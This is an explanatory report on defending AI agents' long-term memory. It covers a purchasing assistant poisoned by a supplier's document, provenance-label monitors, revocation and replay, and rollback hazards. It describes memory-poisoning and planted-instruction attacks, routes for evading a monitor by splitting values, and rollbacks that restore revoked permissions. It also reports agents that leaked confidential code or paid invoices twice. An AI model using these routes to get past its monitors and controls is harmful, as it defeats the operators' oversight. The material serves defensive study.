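| Defence | Direct attack | After an attempt to raise authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
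| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Labels for one session only | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote simplified versions of the other defences, so these aren't success rates for the original systems. The version with labels for one session assumes that stored memory is clean, so it does no better than no defence. The lineage version assumes that summarising breaks the link to the untrusted source, whereas Ouyang and Hou's main tests preserved that link.

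TMA-NM's result of zero also follows largely from its design, because the monitor refuses an uncorroborated action whenever the label is correct. The monitor allowed every corroborated legitimate action in this test, which is more informative. In a separate study, removing the route through two trusted sources reduced task completion from 96% to 77%, so the system is considerably less useful without such sources.

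Louck also reproduced four published memory attacks. They succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. In another test with mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero because the monitor keeps the labels and confirmations in its own record instead of reading them from the rewritten text.

A defence that judged content would have to block much more to give the same protection. Louck had a model score how malicious each memory was and tested different thresholds for blocking. A threshold strict enough to stop every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the strictest threshold that allowed all the legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

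The guarantee depends on the monitor labelling each source correctly and on the trusted sources being independent. In Louck's simulations, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Two sources that draw on the same data can be just as dangerous, unless the monitor detects the connection and counts them as one.

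The monitor also has to work out which memory supplied a value such as an account number. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the number or splitting it across several notes for the model to put together. Louck suggests attaching the label to the value itself as it passes through the system, but leaves a full version of that design to future work.

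### When most of the memory becomes untrusted

Labels are much less useful if almost everything ends up untrusted. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep. The arithmetic is the same as in the fan-in law for erasure. If 10% of the assistant's turns contain untrusted text, spread at random, a summary of a day's 40 turns has only a 1.5% chance of staying trusted (0.9^40), and a note based on four turns has a 66% chance. The share of untrusted turns is probably much higher for an assistant that spends its day reading supplier emails.

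Using one label for a whole session makes the problem worse, since one untrusted email affects every memory from that session. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead labels each memory by the parts of the session that support it. This keeps more memories usable, but an attacker may write text that obscures which part a memory came from, and the system may then trust that memory too much. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and adds a separate list of permitted operations, which still applies when a label is wrong.

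An operator can also check where each value came from instead of judging the context as a whole. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 legitimate actions in which the context also contained untrusted text. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever the context contained any untrusted text blocked all 13. Checking the source of each value allowed nine of them and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

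Someone can also decide to trust a particular item despite its origin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a valid signature from a known software maintainer might justify fewer restrictions on that maintainer's documentation. For the purchasing assistant, a signature could prove that an invoice came from supplier A, but not that supplier A delivered the goods.

Each exception that requires a person's approval brings back the problem of approval fatigue. TMA-NM asks the user to confirm an action when too few trusted sources support it, so requiring three sources instead of two will lead to more requests. Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and at least three for actions with serious or permanent effects, such as large payments. It is unknown how often companies have that many independent sources.

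### False facts that contain no instruction

Some false notes do harm without leading to any action that a label would block. Suppose supplier A falsely claims in a document that supplier B has missed several deliveries. The buyer asks which supplier is more reliable, the assistant recommends supplier A, and the buyer places the order. The payment goes to supplier A's real account, which the register and the bank both confirm.

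TMA-NM doesn't prevent this, because it controls consequential actions, not answers. In Louck's tests, false memories still often biased answers under every defence, including TMA-NM. The system can show the source of a memory alongside the answer, which would help the buyer if they noticed that the complaint about supplier B came from a competitor.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a record of what influenced an answer from a record of the evidence that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without providing any evidence for it. A list of every document the assistant read would therefore be less useful to the buyer than a link from the claim about missed deliveries to a delivery record, or a warning that no such record exists.

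Summaries can also make a doubtful claim look more certain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents sometimes stored a user's claim more confidently than the user had expressed it. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions. Labeling a claim as unconfirmed would preserve some of the original doubt.

Accurate notes can also mislead an agent. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent's behaviour could change depending on which experiences it kept and the order in which it combined them, even when each experience was valid. If the assistant's notes include every late delivery by supplier B but omit those by supplier A, the assistant may recommend the wrong supplier even though each note is accurate and correctly labelled.

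## How can poisoned memory be removed without losing the rest?

A label can prevent a payment to the false bank account, but the note stays in the purchasing assistant's memory and may still influence its answers. By the time the operator discovers the supplier's document at the end of day 74, the assistant has written two weeks of further notes. Most are useful, but some repeat the false claim, and the operator may not be able to tell which from the wording alone.

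The operator can delete the note that came from the document, or restore a copy of the memory saved before the assistant read the document. If the system recorded each memory's lineage, the operator can also revoke every memory that descends from the document, and can then have the model rewrite those memories from the same inputs without the document.

### Deleting one note, or restoring everything

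Deleting the note is quick, but it removes only the copy the operator found. The agent may have written others since, as the *MemoryDojo* tests showed. Agents that turn past tasks into reusable skills have a similar problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SkillJack. A safety detector flagged 98.5% of the poisoned task records but only 11.4% of the skills an agent extracted from them. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still succeeded.

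Restoring a snapshot also removes the copies nobody has found, as long as the snapshot is older than the document and the attacker couldn't reach it. Even a genuine snapshot can cause trouble if it is old, for example by bringing back an approval that the assistant has already used. The assistant also loses everything it has learned since the snapshot. A snapshot from day 60, taken just before the assistant read the document, lacks all 560 turns from the two weeks that followed. The assistant would forget which deliveries arrived late and what the buyer agreed with all twelve suppliers. If the operator isn't sure when the poison arrived and goes back to the end of day 50 to be safe, the loss grows to 24 × 40 = 960 turns.

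A snapshot also restores only the memory. Ding and colleagues point out that "rollback" can mean reverting a stored fact, unwinding a partly completed task, or undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The repairs compared here mostly revert stored facts.

### Selective revocation and replay

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, built a small agent that searches and reads local files and records the parents of everything it stores. After an attack, the operator gives the system one or more suspect inputs, which Uyar calls roots. The repair then works like this:

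1. The system follows the parent records forward from the roots and lists every stored memory or summary that descends from them.
2. It revokes all of these.
3. It finds the steps that wrote them and removes the suspect material from each step's inputs. If a step also used another revoked memory, the system substitutes a clean replacement.
4. It runs only those writing steps again. The agent doesn't repeat its searches or its answers.
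5. If the system can't clean the inputs of a step, it gives up on the selective repair, restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything that came after it.

In one test, the agent read a travel document containing an instruction to consult a restricted file about reimbursements. It saved this instruction as a note and also saved a harmless fact about what contractors can claim. In later sessions, the agent kept opening the restricted file. The repair revoked four stored items and reran two writing steps. The agent then used the public travel policy again and still knew the fact about contractors.

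Uyar argues that the repaired memory is independent of the attack's sources if four conditions hold. All influence between sessions must pass through stored items that the system tracks, and the records of which items each one was derived from must be complete. Rerunning a writing step on the same inputs must give the same result. The list of suspected inputs must include every real source of the attack, though it may also include innocent ones. Uyar doesn't address how an operator would find the source. In the tests, the system was given the source, which was usually a single file.

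The tests used eight chains of tasks with four sessions each. The attack came in the first session, and ordinary work followed in the second. After the repair, the agent did a task in the third session that the poison could affect, and in the fourth it answered a question about something harmless it had learned earlier. Uyar ran each chain with two kinds of memory (separate notes and a rolling summary) and two versions of the attack (explicit and stealthy). This gave 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 poisoned histories, and applying six methods to each made 192 runs. Uyar used fixed rules instead of a language model so that others could reproduce the runs exactly.

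The table shows the results for the explicit attacks. The stealthy ones had little lasting effect even without a repair.

| Method | Attack still works | Correct answers about earlier facts | Model calls after detection, separate notes | Model calls after detection, rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Always | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the root | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Full reset | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
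| Revocation without replay | Never | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback, then replay of all later work | Never | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective revocation and replay | Never | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The deletion in the second row discarded everything the agent had carried forward, so it doesn't show the effect of deleting a single note. Revocation without replay also lost the useful facts, because the same steps had written both the facts and the poison.

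An agent with no repair made 8 calls in the remaining sessions. With separate notes, selective repair therefore added 1 call, compared with 9 for a rollback and full replay. With a rolling summary, it saved no calls because the system had to fall back to the full replay every time. Each version of such a summary normally builds on the one before, so a selective repair can keep little of it.

Uyar then tested two of the chains with separate notes and a real model, the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The attack continued in all six runs without a repair and stopped in all six with selective replay, where the agent also answered both later tasks correctly. Live runs with summaries were less stable, and Uyar doesn't base any claims on them.

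### What replay could keep of the 560 turns

A selective repair would preserve more of the purchasing assistant's work if the document's influence hasn't spread far. Suppose the operator kept a log of everything the assistant read and the memory has a partition for each supplier. If the false claim stayed in supplier A's partition, only the notes from about 560 ÷ 12 ≈ 47 turns can be based on it. The model rewrites those notes and leaves the notes from the other 513 turns unchanged.

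| Repair | Turns whose notes stay as they are | Turns whose notes the model rewrites | Turns lost from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the original note | 560, some still repeating the false claim | 0 | 0 |
| Restore the day-60 snapshot | 0 | 0 | 560 |
| Revoke all descendants, with partitions | 513 | 0 | 47 |
| Revoke and replay, with partitions | 513 | 47 | 0 |
| Revoke and replay, if every session loaded the false note | 0 | 560 | 0 |

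One shared summary can greatly increase the number of turns to rewrite. If the assistant writes an overview of all twelve suppliers at the end of day 68 and loads it in every later session, all 240 turns from days 69 to 74 become descendants of the poisoned document. Adding supplier A's 27 turns from days 61 to 68 brings the total to 267 turns to rewrite and leaves 293 untouched.

Even in the last row of the table, the assistant loses no turns, because the log preserves the information. The lineage reduces how much the model has to rewrite. Rewriting may take only minutes, as it did in Ameur and colleagues' test, but a rewritten note may differ from the old one or omit a detail, so leaving good notes alone has some value.

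The assistant also shouldn't work from a half-repaired memory. Ding and colleagues describe a scheme that first withdraws everything derived from a bad source, then releases each replacement only after checking it and everything it depends on.

### When a revoked memory comes back

Revoking a memory has no effect if the store keeps returning it. Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so people can later check what the agent knew at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems with pairs of company policies, one revoked and one current. In one pair, the revoked policy said that a single reviewer could approve a software release. They asked each system an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

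None of the five systems enforced revocation when the policy change arrived as plain text, as it might in a conversation. Cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies in all nine scenarios without recording that one had replaced the other. Zep recorded the revocation in six scenarios but didn't pass this status on to the application. Graphiti recorded it in four and passed the status on, but its default search still returned revoked facts.

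The results were better when the researchers wrote the records directly in each system's own format. In its default setting, mem0 then withheld the revoked policy, and langmem and cognee deleted the old record. Zep doesn't let anyone write a fact that is already revoked. Graphiti still returned the revoked policy, as did mem0 after the researchers changed one setting. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario, possibly because the old policies used more absolute wording.

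With those two configurations, nine models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. When the search excluded revoked records, they never took it. An instruction to disregard superseded facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was old. Checking where the text came from wouldn't have helped, since both policies came from the company.

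For systems that don't mark revoked facts reliably, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It withholds any record marked as revoked, and the older of any two records that contradict each other. An early version estimated a record's age from its position in the search results. With one store, it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version returns both records if it can't determine which is older, but it still withheld 22 of 132 current facts in the plain-text tests.

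### Cleaning a session that is still running

Uyar's method repairs stored notes and summaries, but a running agent also holds its current conversation, unfinished plans and the key-value cache of intermediate results. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, propose a method that covers these too, which they call execution-state unlearning. They describe the agent's state after step t as

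R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where o_t is what the agent receives at that step and F stands for the model and the harness together. The document arrives at step τ, and the operator acts after step T. The agent has forgotten the document exactly if its state is now the one it would have reached had the document never arrived.

Up to step τ − 1, the real history and this imagined one are identical, so the agent can keep its state from that point. This includes the cache, because a model computes the cached values for each piece of text only from that text and what came before it. The system can therefore cut the cache off just before the document. Everything from step τ onwards might depend on the document, so the system feeds the later inputs through the agent again in order, without the document, and lets it write new summaries and plans. This takes

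T − τ + 1

steps. For the purchasing assistant that is 561, made up of the step in which it read the document and the 560 turns that followed. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always use fewer steps if it starts from the recorded states and can only run the agent forward.

The researchers tested the method on 280 short sessions, divided into three sets, using an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each session the agent learned one piece of information, such as a home address, and used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan. They then applied one of several forgetting methods, gave the agent a task, and checked whether the information appeared.

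| Method | Sessions in which the information leaked, lowest and highest of the three sets |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | 86% to 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86% to 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0% to 72% |
| Remove the source but keep what the agent wrote from it | 39% to 94% |
| Replay without the information | 0% |
| Restart from the beginning without the information | 0% |

Deleting the record made no difference because the running session still contained the information. Telling the agent to forget was less effective than it appeared. When the researchers asked the same agents six different questions, including what they had been told to forget, at least one question got the agent to reveal the information in every session they checked.

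Another test measured whether an objection the user had withdrawn still affected the agent's choice between two similar providers. An agent that had never known of the objection avoided the provider in question 32% of the time. The agent avoided it every time after the researchers deleted the memory record, and 80% of the time after they removed the source but kept the agent's own notes. With replay, the rate returned to 32%. With either kind of deletion, the agent never mentioned the objection, so a search of its answers for the deleted text would have found nothing. A false complaint about supplier B could likewise keep affecting the assistant's recommendations without appearing in them.

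Cutting only the information out of the cache still let it leak in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had computed the later cached values while that text was present.

Replay made the model reprocess an average of 133 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. Most of this saving came from reusing the cache up to the document, since a restart that did the same needed only 202. The rest came from identifying later turns unrelated to the information, which the model could reread instead of writing again. In the test, these turns were known in advance, but an operator would have to identify them.

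### Replaying a past that people took part in

The proof that replay is exact depends on three assumptions. The model must give the same output whenever it gets the same input, which requires control over its random choices. The recorded inputs after step τ must be the ones the agent would have received even without the poisoning. And the agent must not have taken any action in the outside world that the system can't reverse.

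Yao and colleagues ran open models on their own hardware, so they could hold the random choices constant and cut the cache. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface often can't do either, but it could close the session and start a new one from repaired notes.

The second is harder for an assistant that works with people. Suppose that on day 63 the assistant tells the buyer that supplier A has a new bank account, and the buyer replies, "Fine, use the new one from now on." The buyer wrote this only because of the poisoned document. A replay that keeps the reply word for word gives the assistant the false claim again, now from a trusted person. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover human messages that would have been different without the poisoning. Uyar's lineage starts from user messages and tool results, so tracing the document's descendants wouldn't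 find the buyer's reply either. The operator would have to read the buyer's messages from those two weeks and add any that relied on the false claim to the list of suspects.

The third assumption fails as soon as the assistant pays an invoice into the wrong account. Yao and colleagues only simulate such actions during a replay, so the repair doesn't send the money again, but the first payment really happened. If the replay succeeds perfectly, the assistant will remember supplier A's invoice as either unpaid or paid into the right account. An operator would therefore need to add the real payments and messages to the repaired memory from the payment company's and email provider's records.

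### When the agent has to find the poison itself

An operator who doesn't know the source of a poisoned memory might ask the agent to check its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works using 310 cases, each with a false or harmful memory to plant, some good memories to preserve and later tasks. It ran every case on all 24 combinations of two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models.

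The attack planted the harmful memory in 84.2% of cases on average. In those cases, the researchers gave a copy of the poisoned agent a general instruction to run a security check, without saying what the poison was. They told it to compare its memory with the official files in its workspace, correct or delete only what was confirmed to be unsafe, and keep the rest. A second model then compared the memory before and after the check.

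The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of the poisoned cases and preserved all the required good memories in 62.5%. They did both in only 56.1%. The remaining cases divide as follows:

| | All required good memories preserved | At least one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison still present | 6.4% | 7.3% |

A test that checked only whether the poison was gone would have counted the 30.2% as successes. Agents that missed the poison also lost a good memory more than half the time (bottom row), which suggests that thorough clean-up isn't the only cause of the losses.

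The averages hide large differences between configurations. With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, the OpenClaw harness achieved a full repair in 93% of cases and the Hermes harness in 24%. Resistance to an attack also didn't predict recovery from it. When A-MEM replaced OpenClaw's own memory, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded from beginning to end barely changed, from 59.0% to 56.5%, but full repairs rose from 46.3% to 87.6%. Operators therefore need to test repair on the exact combination of harness, memory system and model they use. Small differences between configurations mean little, because each case ran only once per configuration and the judging model agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

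Removing harmful skills can have a similar drawback. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes SafeEvolve, a system that narrows or retires unsafe skills. In two configurations, it reduced the success rate of attacks in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks in later sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

### How rarely researchers study recovery

*MemSecBench* is unusual in testing repair. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback. None of the surveyed works from before 2025 offered rollback, and none from any year reported how often recovery from memory corruption succeeded or what resources it required. Uyar reports both, as do Yao and colleagues, though only for small agents and short histories.

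Counts of defences are even more lopsided. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, identified 452 safeguards in 98 sources on attacks against agents:

| Purpose of the safeguard | Number |
|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 |
| Detect it | 141 |
| Contain the damage | 48 |
| Correct what the attack changed, for example by cleaning memory | 14 |
| Support recovery afterwards, for example by revoking access | 2 |

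Classifying the safeguards took some judgement. The two people who did it initially agreed on the purpose in 69% of the cases they had both recorded, and then settled their differences. But reclassifying a few dozen safeguards wouldn't change the overall picture. The counts describe published research, and companies may have recovery procedures they don't publish.

Benchmarks have the same gap. Chen, Feng and colleagues compared twelve groups of benchmarks and evaluations, and none fully tested either rollback or whether a deletion had worked. Almost all tested whether poisoned content could influence an agent, which is easier to establish because one successful attack is enough. To show that a repair worked, a researcher has to check every place the content could return from.

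### Erasing history or keeping it for repair

Replay needs the same old records that an operator would erase to limit what a thief could read. If the operator erases the text of each turn after r days, a thief who takes the storage gets 40r turns in full, and the operator can fully replay the work after an attack only if they discover it within r days. With r = 14, the operator still has the text from days 61 to 74 at the end of day 74, which is just enough for a full replay. If they had discovered the document a week later, the text from days 61 to 67 would be gone, and the model could no longer rewrite the notes from those 280 turns.

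Some designs protect the evidence by storing the history in a ledger that can't be changed. Ding and colleagues observe that an operator can't delete personal data from such a ledger on request without breaking the ledger's own rules. A record of what each item was derived from eases the conflict because it lets the operator find and delete everything derived from one item, but this works only if the agent's summaries still identify their sources.

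The operator can keep the list of which memory came from which for longer than the text of the memories. Revocation needs only this list, which contains no text. If the operator keeps the list for a year and the text for two weeks, and discovers a poisoned document after six months, they can still revoke every memory derived from it, but they can't rewrite those memories.

The operator could also encrypt the log with a public key and keep the private key offline. The assistant's machine could then add to the log but not read it, and a thief who took only that machine's storage couldn't read it either. Neither Uyar nor Yao and colleagues tested such a log. Encryption also wouldn't satisfy a supplier who wants its data erased, because the company could still decrypt it.

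Chen, Feng and colleagues advise operators to quarantine suspect memories and save their lineage before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. An attacker could exploit a careless deletion. Suppose supplier A planted the false claim and on day 70 asks the company to erase the document. If the buyer deletes only the document, investigators lose their best evidence, and the assistant keeps the summary that repeats the claim. With a system such as LinEra, which makes a source's descendants unreadable along with it, the same request would remove the summary too.

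## Can restoring an earlier state reopen the hole?

An operator who can't work out what the poison has affected may have to restore the agent from a recovery point, a saved earlier state. Suppose the purchasing assistant's operator does this on day 75, using a copy made just before the assistant read the supplier's document on day 60. The copy is authentic and contains nothing from that document. But after the copy was made, the assistant paid invoices, and on day 65 the buyer withdrew the assistant's permission to order from supplier F. The restored memory has no record of the payments or the withdrawal, so the assistant may pay the invoices again or order from supplier F.

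*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sums up the problem as "Correct rollback does not imply secure recovery". A restore can bring back every saved file correctly and still pair the agent's memory from day 60 with the bank's records from day 75, a combination that never existed before the restore.

### Paying the same invoice twice

Banks and other services often use reference numbers to catch duplicate requests. If a connection fails and a program sends the same payment again with the same number, the bank recognises it and doesn't pay twice.

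*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection can fail with an agent. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number, and the bank pays. A receipt service that Bob controls then returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The harness automatically restores the state from before the payment, and the agent writes the request again with a new reference number. The bank therefore treats it as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

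The bank's check relies on a retry repeating the original request exactly. But a language model writes each request anew, and rounding differences in graphics processors can change its output even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's restore function, an open model and a simulated bank. A duplicate action occurred in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They placed the recovery point just before the irreversible step, so the result shows that restoring causes duplicates but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, such as emails sent twice and repeated charges. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

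Saving the agent's state right after each payment doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may crash between the payment and the save. If it saves first, a crash before the payment leaves a record of a payment that never happened. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and resource changes, with a failure between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 cases, and saving first did so in 93.

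The outside service therefore has to help catch repeated requests. For example, a fixed program could derive the payment's reference number from the supplier's invoice number, so that every attempt to pay that invoice carries the same reference. The bank could then recognise a second attempt even if the agent's restored memory has no record of the first.

### Using an approval again

A restore can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token that should work only once. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the server checks only the token's signature, which is still valid, it accepts the token again.

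The server accepted reused tokens in both trials in which it kept no record of which tokens had been used. When it kept a record, it rejected every reused token. Two trials are very few, but repeating the test would add little because the result follows from what the server checks.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log on the details that matter, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignores those that normally vary, such as reference numbers. If the new request matches a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without sending the request. If they differ in substance, it blocks the new request until someone explicitly starts a separate branch of work. It also warns the agent about credentials the agent has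 already used.

The researchers had not yet built ACRFence, so its accuracy is unknown. They note that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it. If a supplier is legitimately owed the same amount twice, the model might also mistake the second payment for a repeat.

Two programs that load the same saved state can cause similar trouble even if nobody restores an earlier one. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested this with LangGraph, a framework in which an agent can save its state and pause until a person approves the next step. When 16 processes resumed the same paused agent simultaneously, a single approval triggered the approved action 16 times, in all 10 runs with each of two databases. LangGraph ignored a repeated approval that arrived after the work had finished, so a test that sent approvals one after another would have missed the fault.

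Whether the action could happen twice depended on where the system recorded that an approval had been used. Khan's standard repair tool tracked resumes separately in each process, so with two processes the action still happened twice in all 10 runs. An optional version makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before doing anything else. With that version, one process succeeded in each run and the others stopped before acting.

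A repeated step can also be impossible to detect from the agent's own state. According to the documentation for CrewAI, another framework, a restore would not repeat completed work. Khan found that a restore did repeat a completed step, but it also reset the agent's running total, so the final total was correct. The repetition was visible only in a separate log of outside actions.

### Restoring only part of the agent

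Few recovery points cover everything an agent depends on. Some frameworks save the conversation and the list of finished steps but not the files the agent is working on, while others mainly save the files. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five frameworks (1,735 runs). They restored a randomly chosen recovery point from each run and checked for five kinds of failure, several of which could occur together.

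| Failure after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The recovery point left out some of the agent's own state | 67.2% |
| Saved parts of the agent came from inconsistent moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside the agent had changed since the save | 11.4% |
| The agent repeated a step and got a different result that mattered | 67.7% |
| The agent lost its record of an outside action | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues used a broad definition, counting a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could alter the outcome of the task. These figures don't measure how often attacks succeed. The last figure is low partly because few of the tasks involved lasting actions on outside services. An assistant that makes payments every day would have many more chances to lose a payment record.

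In one demonstration, a coding agent removed malware from a software project, and the cleaned version passed a security check. A rollback then restored the infected files, but the agent still had the genuine passing result and released the infected version as verified. The purchasing assistant could make a similar mistake if a restore changed supplier A's bank details back to an older account but left in place a note that staff had checked them.

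A more complete recovery point prevents some of these failures. One of the five systems, E2B, saves the files and memory of a whole isolated machine, including running programs, and had neither of the first two failures. But a snapshot of the agent's machine can't include the bank's records or the buyer's current wishes.

### Why a signature rolls back with the data

In the cases so far, somebody requested the restore or the harness ran it after a crash. An attacker who can write to the machine's storage may also secretly replace the agent's memory with an older version. This attacker needs more access than a supplier who plants text in a document, but doesn't have to write anything false.

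*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an example in which a company's memory file lists the services that may review its code. The first version approves an outside vendor. A later version withdraws that approval for confidential code and names an internal service instead. The attacker stops the agent, restores its earlier state and lets it resume. When a user asks for a review of confidential code, the agent sends the code to the outside vendor. With an unprotected harness, this happened in all 10 trials.

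A filter that looks for malicious instructions finds nothing wrong with the old file, because the company wrote it. Signing each version and storing the signature beside it doesn't help either, because the attacker can restore the old file with its old signature, and the two still match. The attacker can also restore an old version number or fingerprint if it is stored in the same place. A signature can show who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is the latest version. To check that a file is current, which is called checking its freshness, the harness needs a reference that the attacker can't restore to an earlier state.

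### How ElephantAgent checks for freshness

ElephantAgent keeps this reference in a ledger on other machines. A guard program, which runs with the agent in a trusted execution environment, checks the agent's state before each user request:

1. At the start, the user approves the agent's tools and memory. The guard computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any part changes, and stores it as the ledger's first entry.
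2. When a request arrives, the guard computes the hash again from the current tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and protected notes.
3. It sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger returns its latest entry, signed together with that number, so an attacker can't pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. If the hash and the entry number match, the guard gives the agent exactly the content it has just checked. If they don't, it stops the request before the model receives anything.
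5. After the agent finishes, the guard computes the hash of the new state and adds it to the ledger as the next entry. Only then does it save the new state on the agent's machine.

If someone edits an instruction file by hand, the user has to approve that exact change before the guard will accept it.

If each of the purchasing assistant's turns added one entry, the ledger would reach entry 2,400 at the end of day 60 and entry 2,960 at the end of day 74. If an attacker then restored the day-60 files, the assistant's state would match entry 2,400 rather than the latest entry, 2,960, so the guard would stop the assistant.

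Jin and colleagues compared this design with five other defences. They tested the rollback and a tool provider that changed its tool's description after the user approved it. The table shows the number of trials, out of 10, in which confidential text leaked.

| Defence | What it relies on | Changed tool description | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own caution | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage | Signed memories with recorded sources | 10 | 10 |
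| A-MemGuard | Consistency between memories | 10 | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Stored fingerprints of approved tools | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Limits on where information may flow | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Removing instructions from tool results | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | A ledger on other machines | 0 | 0 |

Tool pinning stopped every changed tool description but no rollbacks, because rolling back also restored its earlier fingerprints. A-MemGuard prevented three leaks when its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe. The MemLineage result comes from a third party's version because the original code wasn't public. ElephantAgent's zeros follow from its design as long as the guard and the ledger work correctly. The researchers also made 140 attempts to defeat those two parts, such as impersonating the ledger or crashing the guard during an update, all of which failed.

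On five coding tasks, the agent took 1.02 to 1.07 times as long with ElephantAgent as without it, after the researchers removed variation in the model's speed. The guard hashes the whole protected state each time, so the delay grows with the agent's history. Jin and colleagues suggest hashing only what has changed, which would matter more for an agent that runs for months. ElephantAgent also stops working if it can't reach the ledger, which gives an attacker a way to shut the agent down.

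### Text the agent accepted in normal use

The check detects changes made outside the agent's normal workflow. The purchasing assistant read the supplier's document as part of its ordinary work, so the guard would record the resulting memory as the latest valid state. It would then reject the clean copy saved before the assistant read the document as a rollback, unless a trusted person started a formal recovery.

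Jin and colleagues tested such a recovery on 10 sessions in which a web service's reply contained a planted instruction. The guard verified the recorded history and released it to an auditor, here another AI model. In all 10 sessions, the auditor correctly identified the third of five steps as the point where the instruction entered, and it raised no alarm in 10 clean sessions. The guard then restored the state from step 2 and started a new ledger. It closed the old ledger with an entry that no real state can match, so an attacker couldn't bring back the poisoned version.

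The sessions were short, and the auditor had to look for instructions that departed from the user's intent. Finding a false bank account number among 560 turns would probably be harder.

The recovery is also a deliberate rollback and has the same dangers as any other. If the assistant's memory file is the only record of the buyer's decision about supplier F, recovering the day-60 version brings back the old permission, and the new ledger starts from that version. The user has to make such changes again. ElephantAgent also doesn't guarantee that each outside action happens only once, although its verified history can help an operator check which payments went through.

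### Authority that copies and restores can't increase

A restored agent can't regain an old permission from its memory if the permission was never stored there. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose recording permissions and spending in an external ledger and sending every protected action through a broker that checks it against the ledger. They designed this system for agents that rewrite their own code and produce successors, but it also covers an agent restored from an old copy.

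Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and makes two copies of itself. If each copy inherits the same limit, they can spend 200 units between them without either one exceeding its limit. Zhu and Wang prevent this by requiring that

total spent by all versions + total still available to active versions ≤ original grant

When an agent splits, its copies must share its remaining units. If it has used 25 of its 100 units, it could give one copy 40 and the other 35. The ledger activates the copies and deactivates the original in a single step, so the original can't keep using units alongside them. If the operator later revokes an earlier version's authority, every version descended from it loses its authority too. If a copy was offline at the time, its next action is blocked.

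A restored agent counts as a new version, even if its files are identical to those of an old one. It needs a new authorisation, can't use the old version's approvals, and doesn't get back anything that earlier versions spent. In one test, an agent had spent 90 of 100 units, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

Suppose the buyer gives the purchasing assistant a budget of £10,000, and it has spent £4,000 by the end of day 60 and £9,000 by the end of day 74. Its restored memory shows £6,000 left, so if that figure set the limit, total spending could reach £15,000. The external ledger would allow only another £1,000, though a repeated payment with a new reference number could still go through if it fitted within that amount.

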